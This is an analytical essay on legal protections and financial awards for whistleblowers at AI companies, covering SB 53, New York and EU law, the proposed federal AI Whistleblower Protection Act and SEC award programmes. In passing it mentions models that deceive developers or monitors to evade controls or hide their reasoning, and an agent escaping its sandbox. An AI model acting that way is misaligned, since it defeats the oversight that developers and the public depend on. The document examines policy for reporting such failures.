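California filled part of the gap by making more conduct illegal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, have heavier duties and must follow their own safety frameworks. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith. Breaking these rules violates state law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, calls this the Act's main success because employees can now correct a company's misleading safety claims, though only to the authorities.

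Developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, but one kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The models that Mills's sources described, which hid their reasoning from monitors, might qualify. If the developer did not report such an incident, any employee could report the failure to notify. Employees may struggle to find out whether the company has notified the state, because the notifications are exempt from public-records requests, but they need only reasonable cause to believe that it has not.

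SB 53 protects far fewer people when the danger they report breaks no law. It then covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could include everyone who works on information security, since they guard against the theft of models, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until it does, many employees cannot know whether they are protected.

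Covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident which

- kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and
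- involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

A fall in share values doesn't count towards the billion. LawAI notes that the definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. Deaths that accumulate through many separate incidents may fall outside it too.

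It is hard to predict whether a new kind of failure could injure 51 people or only 49. LawAI fears that this uncertainty will deter whistleblowers, and Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the failure could injure enough people, not proof, and the Act sets no minimum probability. But employees whose careers are at risk may not find that standard very reassuring.

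A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect an employee who publishes a warning, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person reporting gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly raises a poorly founded worry could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the retaliation section if the company identifies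 them and retaliates. LawAI thinks companies could often identify anonymous reporters, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the developer's decision, and the developer must then meet the clear-and-convincing standard. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The order stays in force during an appeal. The employee can also recover legal fees.

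The fines are much weaker. Breaking the Act's safety rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but LawAI puts the penalty for retaliation at only $10,000, half a percent of the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. A damages award could be far larger, but nobody yet knows how courts would treat equity. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported pay data in which the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They think existing case law makes lost equity recoverable, but want legislation to make this explicit. They also warn that foreign employees who lose their visas along with their jobs may struggle to pursue a claim. Koch runs AIWI, and LawAI has published Ganz's work on SB 53, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

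Protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a disclosure. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, which is the situation the catastrophic-risk provision covers. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised report on the disclosures his office has reviewed, which should give outsiders a first indication of whether anyone uses this route.

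### How the protection narrowed

Early drafts of SB 53 covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened also favoured wide coverage. Dozens of lines in the bill changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, and the revised version contained the narrow definition of a covered employee.

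The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits. Not every change weakened the bill. An earlier analysis by the same committee gave the casualty threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the Act now counts more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

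Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor, said they were made because companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. If too many people had access to the protections, Gandhi said, the number who might use them unfairly would go "really high".

The worry about false or malicious reports is reasonable, since each additional person who can report may be mistaken. It is a better explanation for excluding ordinary employees than the worry about publicity. SB 53 protects only reports made to people inside the company or to public authorities. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. An engineer outside the safety team who reported on the same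 terms could do little to embarrass the company publicly. A more likely problem is that the attorney general's staff would have more weak reports to read.

Some critics say the Act's whistleblower protections are too weak, while others say they go too far. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a critical safety incident unprecedented and faults the Act for lacking a proper time limit for claims and proper remedies. Out of Control's blog post *More on SB 53* argues that the whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections.

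Covered employees may report a danger resulting from a foreseeable risk, so they can speak before anyone is hurt. A common criticism, made by San Francisco Public Press, is that employees mostly get protection only after harm has occurred. This is wrong. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but for whistleblowers that list mainly defines which employees are covered, based on their jobs.

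### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law already does much of what SB 53's early drafts attempted. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, as well as individual contractors, who report a violation of law or what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers them whether or not they work on safety, and it sets no threshold of 50 casualties. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators. They must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, as well as punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

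New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. According to San Francisco Public Press, it leaves whistleblower protection to existing state law. This is a limited weakness, because section 740 of the state's labor law is broader than SB 53 and employees will be able to report breaches of the RAISE Act as violations under it.

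In September 2026, without waiting for the Act, Attorney General Letitia James asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office can already enforce state data-security law and pursue hacking and fraud. In a note on Mondaq, a law firm told companies to expect more whistleblowing and warned that acting against an employee who has complained, or might be about to, carries significant legal risk.

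In November, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and supply technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Insiders often stay silent because they fear that nobody who receives their report will understand it, and the unit should help with that. But the invitation to send tips did not change the law on retaliation. Someone employed in California can use the portal, but would still normally depend on California law if the company fired them.

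Crowell & Moring lists Illinois, California and New York as states whose laws require frontier developers to report on safety and critical incidents. Illinois insiders can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act for protection against retaliation. Since January 2025, the act has covered good-faith reports to a supervisor or government agency about a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. This standard is again closer to New York's than to SB 53's.

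### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group of people, including contractors, board members, volunteers, job applicants and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Hiding a dangerous capability could therefore be illegal in the EU even though it would be legal in most of the United States. However, these duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

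An insider can report internally or go straight to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, before the legal protection applied. Under the Directive, the recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch want US legislators to copy these deadlines. An employer that harms an insider after a report must prove that it had proper grounds unrelated to the report.

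The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public. Insiders may publish if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. They may also publish at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. Ganz and Koch recommend against asking for this protection in American bills because it would be unprecedented there.

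Britain is outside the Directive, so its own Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 is what matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London. The Act protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law has been broken. An employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation to a worker who loses their job for such a disclosure.

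British law protects workers most readily when they report to their employer. It protects reports to a regulator on nearly the same terms only if the government has prescribed that regulator for the subject, and Britain has no general AI regulator. Disclosure to anyone else, including a journalist, has to pass a harder test. The worker must believe the information to be substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have told the employer already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The tribunal then decides whether the disclosure was reasonable, considering who received it and how serious the danger was.

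### One researcher and four recipients

A hypothetical researcher in San Francisco works on making training cheaper. She finds that a new model, which the company uses only internally, gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon if she words her requests in a way the safety tests don't cover. Managers have known for weeks. As far as she can tell, the company has not broken its framework or told anyone that the model is safe, so the failure is of kind (c). She considers telling her manager, a regulator, METR and a newspaper.

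The table shows which of these conversations each regime would protect. The rows for New York, the EU and the UK show the protection she would have if she worked there instead.

| Regime | Manager | Regulator | METR | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only for fraud or an SEC breach at a listed company | Same | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she has also told the SEC of a securities violation | SEC only, for a securities violation | No | No |
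| California, outside safety | Only if she suspects a violation of law | Same | No | No |
| California, covered employee | Yes, if the danger meets the threshold | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes, normally after telling the employer | No | No |
| EU | If she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same | Doubtful | Under strict conditions |
| UK | Yes | Yes, if prescribed for the subject | Under the harder test | Under the harder test |

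Telling her manager is unlikely to breach confidentiality, because the manager is entitled to know the company's secrets. But if the company then fires her for it, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 clearly helps her, because she suspects no violation and managing the risk of incidents is not her job. A colleague on the safety team could tell the same manager the same thing and be protected, because a biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people.

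Going to the attorney general could be riskier for her than telling her manager. She would have no more protection, and because she is not reporting a suspected violation, the federal trade-secret immunity may not cover her. But if she had reasonable cause to believe that managers had assessed the new capability and left it out of the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires, she would be reporting a violation of law, and section 1102.5 would protect her despite her job. A lawyer would therefore probably start by looking for a broken rule, even though the danger to the public is the same either way.

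METR might understand her finding better than any official would, but it is neither a public authority nor her employer. No US law in the table would protect her for telling METR, even if she worked on safety and the company had broken the law. She would have to rely on the company's permission, and the dispute over Korbak's dismissal shows how uncertain that can be. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation. In Britain she could argue that her disclosure was protected, since a tribunal would consider who received the information, and telling an expert body that keeps it confidential is easier to defend than telling the press.

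None of the US laws in the table would protect her if she went to the newspaper. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning, not the channel. For now, her main defence would be that the company might not identify her. Even if the reporter leaves out her name, the company can check who ran those requests on the model.

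## The case for protecting insiders without paying them

A share of any penalty would not help the San Francisco researcher, because her company has broken no law and so has no penalty to pay. She needs to know that she will keep her job if she tells a manager or an official what the model can do. Supporters of protection without payment think many AI insiders are in her position.

Supporters of this approach argue that people who report wrongdoing mostly act on conscience, as at least 26 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers seem to have done. In their view, such people already have a reason to speak but are afraid to. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, Smulison says that insiders risk their careers and savings and that restrictive severance agreements discourage them from going to the government. He gives no figures for how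 many people stay silent as a result.

Protection lowers r·L, the expected loss from retaliation in the first section's inequality. The invented insider there had a one-half chance of losing $2 million, an expected loss of $1 million. Suppose a new law made the company repay the whole loss, and an insider who suffered retaliation had a 60% chance of winning the case. The expected loss would fall to $400,000. If the prospect of losing in court also halved the chance of retaliation, it would fall to $200,000. Protection doesn't depend on a penalty, so it works as well for kind (c), dangerous conduct that breaks no law, as for fraud.

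Protection can also cover an insider who privately warns a manager who can stop a training run that afternoon, whereas a public body usually pays only for information it receives. A company will also find it harder to accuse an unpaid witness of speaking for money. But awards could still help. If a law left an insider with an expected loss of $200,000, an award could cover it whenever a penalty was available. The case for protection alone is therefore strongest for kind (c).

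### What the AWPA would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA) would give people who work on AI their own federal protection. It would cover reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology that is at least state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 warning that China could infiltrate OpenAI would probably count as reporting one. The definition probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes from its sandbox, because nobody has acquired the agent.

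An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would extend federal protection to reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. It could cover a report that a model deceives its monitors, even if the company had not broken any rule or misled investors.

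The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, whereas SB 53 sets one for reports of dangers that break no law. The danger must still be specific, so a report that a particular model explained how to culture a pathogen would be easier to defend than a general warning about where AI is heading.

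Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that insiders would only have to act in good faith, not prove that anyone had broken the law. The bill is slightly stricter, because insiders must reasonably believe that what they report is a vulnerability or a violation. An honest belief with no basis would not be enough.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any job, regardless of the company's revenue or the model's computing power. A red-teamer on a three-month contract would have the same protection as a head of safety, and so would a nurse who found that a hospital's diagnostic AI was endangering patients.

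All of them could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or act. The bill would also protect people who testify in or assist an official investigation.

The bill would not protect disclosure to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The bill would not cover that kind of disclosure.

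The bill voids any waiver of the rights it grants, including an agreement to go to arbitration before seeking relief. That would help a former employee who had signed a confidentiality agreement and then went to a regulator. The bill might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, because it bans retaliation only for making reports and helping with investigations, not for refusing to sign an agreement.

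An insider who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the insider had not delayed the case in bad faith, the insider could sue in federal district court and ask for a jury. The Legal 500 notes that the bill allows six years to bring a claim, compared with the three years federal employees generally have.

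The six-year deadline could mislead people because it applies to the lawsuit, not to the complaint that must first go to the Secretary. For that complaint, the bill uses the procedure in the aviation industry's whistleblower law, which gives workers only 90 days. The AWPA sets no other deadline for the complaint, so an insider who waited a year might already have lost the chance to sue.

An insider who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The Secretary or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. These remedies all require retaliation, so an insider who kept the job would receive nothing, even if the report had prevented a disaster.

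### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) reviewed the bill for two non-profits that want Congress to pass it, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA). They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

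They object that the phrase creates a second burden of proof that, they say, no comparable statute imposes. An insider would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so courts might take years to settle what it means. Until then, a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the insider had no protection.

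Suppose a company fires a tester who told a regulator that its model helps users make a nerve agent. The company had added a filter the week before the tester's disclosure. Under the federal employees' standard, a judge would ask whether the danger was substantial and specific. Under the AWPA, the company could also argue that the filter was an appropriate response. The judge might then have to assess a technical safeguard before considering why the company fired the tester.

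There is a reasonable case for keeping the phrase. Calling it a double burden overstates the problem, because the bill's "reasonably believes" standard applies to the company's response as well as to the danger. The tester would need good grounds for thinking the filter inadequate, such as test runs in which it failed, but would not have to prove it inadequate.

AI companies also employ people to look for danger, and a careful company regularly finds dangerous behaviour in its models and fixes it. If danger alone were enough for protection, the law would protect an employee who sent a routine test result to any member of Congress while colleagues were already working on the problem. The phrase limits protection to cases where the company seems to be at fault. It also gives the company a reason to respond quickly and keep a record of what it did.

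These are good replies, but they don't deal with the first few hours after a discovery. In the earlier example, managers had known about the biological-weapon problem for weeks, so the researcher might reasonably think they had failed to respond. If she had found it this morning and told her manager this afternoon, the company would have had no time to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect the earliest report she could make, which is also the most useful. Congress could solve this by protecting every internal report of a substantial and specific danger, and making an inadequate response a condition of protection only when an insider goes outside the company. Deleting the phrase would be simpler and would let courts rely on about three decades of case law.

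### Other proposed amendments

The AWPA would also leave evaluators' staff exposed to retaliation. Their organisation often tests a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so the developer is not their employer. If one of them reported that a developer had published only its favourable test results, the bill would not clearly stop the developer from retaliating. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

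They support this with the early history of Sarbanes-Oxley. The Department of Labor read the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a listed company's contractors.

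Another gap is that the first part of the definition of "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law, although the states have so far written most of the rules for AI developers. An employee who reported that a developer had skipped a test required by SB 53 would also have to show a substantial and specific danger, or rely on California's own protection. Gitau and colleagues would add breaches of state AI laws, but they admit that this would complicate a federal statute.

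The table lists their other main proposals.

| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Companies may still use agreements that discourage reports. | Ban such agreements, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. |
| "Back pay" may not include equity. | Name equity explicitly. |
| Insiders on work visas may have to leave the country. | Let them stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. |
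| Companies pay no fine for retaliating. | Fine them up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, and make wilful retaliation a crime. |
| Insiders have no protection if they go public. | Protect them if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. |

The proposal on equity addresses a large loss. The median Anthropic engineer receives roughly half of each year's pay in equity, so doubling only the cash half would produce about one normal year's pay. An insider who also forfeited shares from earlier years could still be far worse off. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably already allows insiders to recover equity, but there is little case law. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeals court held that stock options were not wages.

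The fine would make retaliation expensive even for a rich company. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, a 1% fine would be $50 million, which is 5,000 times the $10,000 that LawAI gives as SB 53's penalty for retaliation. But proposing a fine this large might also turn companies against a bill that has so far attracted support from both parties.

Protection for insiders who go public may be the hardest to pass. Ganz and Koch, two of the four people who proposed it, wrote a guide that advises against asking for it because they considered it unprecedented in the US. But the Whistleblower Protection Act already gives federal employees a version of it, covering their disclosures to the press unless a statute or a secrecy classification forbids them. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had gone to a reporter.

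### The bill's progress in Congress

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AWPA on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the House version. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which he does not chair. In June, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, neither chamber had passed it.

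In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, though they credit the amendment with adding them.

In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to pass AI legislation before the November midterm elections. Late that month, Grassley tried to pass the AWPA by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and The Legal 500's account of it does not include a reason or the name of any objector.

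Other bills met the same obstacle in the last week before the election campaign, when senators from both parties objected to one another's bills, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). The Kids Online Safety Act was among those that failed, while a transfer of land and water rights to a small Colorado city passed. Separate talks between the parties on AI safety had also stalled, Everett and Gold reported on 29 September in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Since one senator out of 100 can block unanimous consent, the AWPA's failure is little evidence of whether a majority would vote for it.

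Broader AI bills could also change what insiders may safely report. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, includes whistleblower protections, although Sayidali and colleagues consider the AWPA stronger. The draft would freeze state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the freeze covered SB 53, insiders might gain federal protection but have fewer state violations to report.

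The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan, raises a similar problem. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand and expanding incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. New federal duties would help insiders if Congress also passed the AWPA, because breaching any of those duties would count as an AI violation under the AWPA.

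Tying whistleblower protection to wider regulation is risky, though. Utah's HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and required large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed the whole bill as "unfixable".

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the midterms, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will lose his chairmanship in January. Unless the AWPA passes before the old Congress ends that month, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The defence bill was still open in early December, but much of the effort to amend it concerned chip exports to China.

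A Democratic majority would not necessarily hurt the AWPA, since half of its original Senate sponsors were Democrats. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI safety legislation. Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and their committees will want insiders to testify. The bill would protect those witnesses from retaliation, but the investigations may begin before Congress passes it.

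### Whether protection comes too late

The main objection to relying on protection is that courts can help only after a company has retaliated. By then the insider has lost a salary and perhaps a visa, and the public may already be using the dangerous model. Companies also rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove OpenAI was retaliating when it dismissed the executive who had opposed its "adult mode".

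Supporters reply that the law can put most of the burden of proof on the company. The AWPA would divide it as Sarbanes-Oxley does. If the executive's warnings had qualified for protection, their timing might have been enough to show that they contributed to her dismissal. She could still have lost, but OpenAI would have had to produce strong evidence of the sex discrimination it alleged, instead of leaving the allegation unexplained.

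Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company acts against an insider within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. California already has a similar rule. A 90-day window would be a crude test for safety staff, who routinely report dangers as part of their work. Almost any dismissal of a tester, even a deserved one, would fall within 90 days of a report and be presumed retaliatory. A company could also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to dismiss an employee who had reported only once.

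Burden-of-proof rules also help only people the law covers. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley cases failed because the law did not cover the worker's employer, before anyone had to decide why the company had acted. An AI company could likewise win by showing that an insider had no reasonable basis for thinking its response was inadequate. The wording of the AWPA's definitions is therefore at least as important as its burden of proof.

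Delay is easier to reduce. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to keep insiders in their jobs while a case continues. The AWPA borrows an aviation procedure that lets the Department of Labor order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, so the bill may already provide part of this. But a company could reinstate a researcher and still keep her away from its newest models, so she could no longer see their safety failures.

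The threat of a lawsuit can deter retaliation if managers expect to lose, and it can reassure insiders who know this. It offers much less protection against other employers. The AWPA forbids blacklisting, but a rival that quietly declines to interview a known whistleblower leaves almost no evidence to take to court. In an industry with few leading employers, these lost job prospects could be a large part of what an insider risks, and neither reinstatement nor double back pay would make up for them.

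## The case for paying insiders a share of the penalty

A blacklisted researcher may never be able to prove why nobody will interview her, so a court is unlikely to compensate her. An award could, because the public body pays for her information and does not require her to prove any losses. Supporters also hope that money will attract people who would not come forward for protection from retaliation alone, including colleagues who helped to hide the failure.

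The US government already pays whistleblowers in several fields. Proposals to do the same in AI usually follow the SEC programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act.

### How the SEC turns a tip into an award

Suppose an engineer has messages showing that executives told investors the company's monitoring worked when they knew it didn't. She sends the SEC a tip through its website. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits it for her, though the SEC must learn her identity before it pays her. SEC staff then decide whether to open an investigation or pass the tip to colleagues who are already running one.

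If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, which she can contest, and the SEC then issues a final order. The award is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to staff and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of the final order.

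Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the maximum share, 30%, if that would come to no more than $5 million and nothing in their conduct counts against them. In larger cases, staff consider how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Using the company's own reporting system can raise the share. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

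Many claims for an award fail. An insider must give the SEC new information herself, before it asks her about the subject, and staff must use that information in the successful case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty* that an anonymous tipster who had not given his information directly to the SEC challenged the denial of his award in a federal appeals court, where the judges appeared split at the hearing. An insider who told only METR or a newspaper could therefore expect no award, even if the news led to an SEC case. If she tells her employer first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as made on the day she told her employer.

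Some people are normally ineligible for an award because of their jobs, including employees who mainly do compliance or internal audit work. These employees can still claim if they reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier or need to prevent substantial harm to investors. The SEC might put some AI safety staff in this group, such as those who check that a company follows the framework required by SB 53. SB 53 protects these staff best, but they could find it harder to earn an award than an engineer who came across the same messages by chance.

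### What the SEC pays, and how long it takes

In the year to September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The table compares recent awards with the money the SEC obtained orders for each year, using figures from National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus*.

| Fiscal year | Awards | Monetary relief ordered |
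|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | $255 million | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | about $60 million | $17.9 billion ($2.7 billion as adjusted by the SEC) |
| 2026 | more than $158 million | $1.1 billion |

A few large awards account for much of the total. One whistleblower, whose tip led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, received more than $50 million in April 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). That was nearly a third of the year's award money. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the same fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but even they disagree about the trend. Smoak thinks the SEC is still less generous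 than it was in the days of blockbuster awards (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

The ratio of 65 award recipients to 26,000 tips, about one in 400, is a poor guide to the chances of an insider with documents, because most awards relate to tips from earlier years and two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025.

The fall in monetary relief is more worrying for future whistleblowers, because money from current cases funds later awards. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case in 2026 and the SEC collected all the money ordered, the awards could not exceed about $330 million. National Law Review also reports that the SEC's enforcement division lost 18% of its staff after the new administration took office.

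Whistleblowers wait years for an SEC award, although the agency's 2025 report gives no average. The SEC has said that fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results, and the whistleblower can claim an award only after that. A car-safety case shows how long the whole process can take. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, told the US road-safety regulator in 2016 that the company was mishandling an engine defect. Hyundai fired him that year. The regulator penalised Hyundai and its affiliate Kia in 2020 and paid him more than $24 million in 2021, the first award under a law that Congress had modelled on the SEC's programme. The penalties nominally totalled $210 million, but his 30% share applied only to the $81 million the companies paid in cash.

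### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private person bring a *qui tam* suit against a company that has cheated the federal government. The whistleblower files a complaint under seal, hidden from the company, and gives the Justice Department the evidence. The department has at least 60 days to investigate and often gets extensions. If it takes over the case, the whistleblower receives 15–25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25–30%. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

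If SEC staff ignore a tip, the tipster can do little about it. A *qui tam* plaintiff can pursue the case without the government, but she needs a lawyer willing to fund years of litigation, and her name normally becomes public when the court lifts the seal.

Brian Markus, who ran cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued the company in 2015, after it dismissed him. He alleged that it had misled defence agencies about how well it met their security rules. The Justice Department declined to take over the case. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million. His compliance duties might have made him ineligible for an SEC award but did not matter under the False Claims Act. His case is probably the closest precedent for an AI insider who knows that a company has hidden poor security from a government customer.

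Other agencies also pay whistleblowers. The US derivatives regulator awarded more than $11 million to 14 people in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). Britain has traditionally been warier of paying informants, but in November 2025 its tax authority began offering 15–30% of the tax it recovers from a tip if the amount is at least £1.5 million. That scheme covers only tax, so it would not reward an insider at Google DeepMind for reporting a dangerous model.

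### AI failures that could already earn an award

An AI insider is most likely to qualify for a reward by exposing a false statement to investors or government customers (kind (a) in the first section). The law against securities fraud covers private sales of shares, so the SEC can also act against unlisted companies. In 2018 it charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never listed its shares, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. An AI developer could face similar charges if it raised money by assuring private investors that it could contain its agents when its own tests had shown otherwise.

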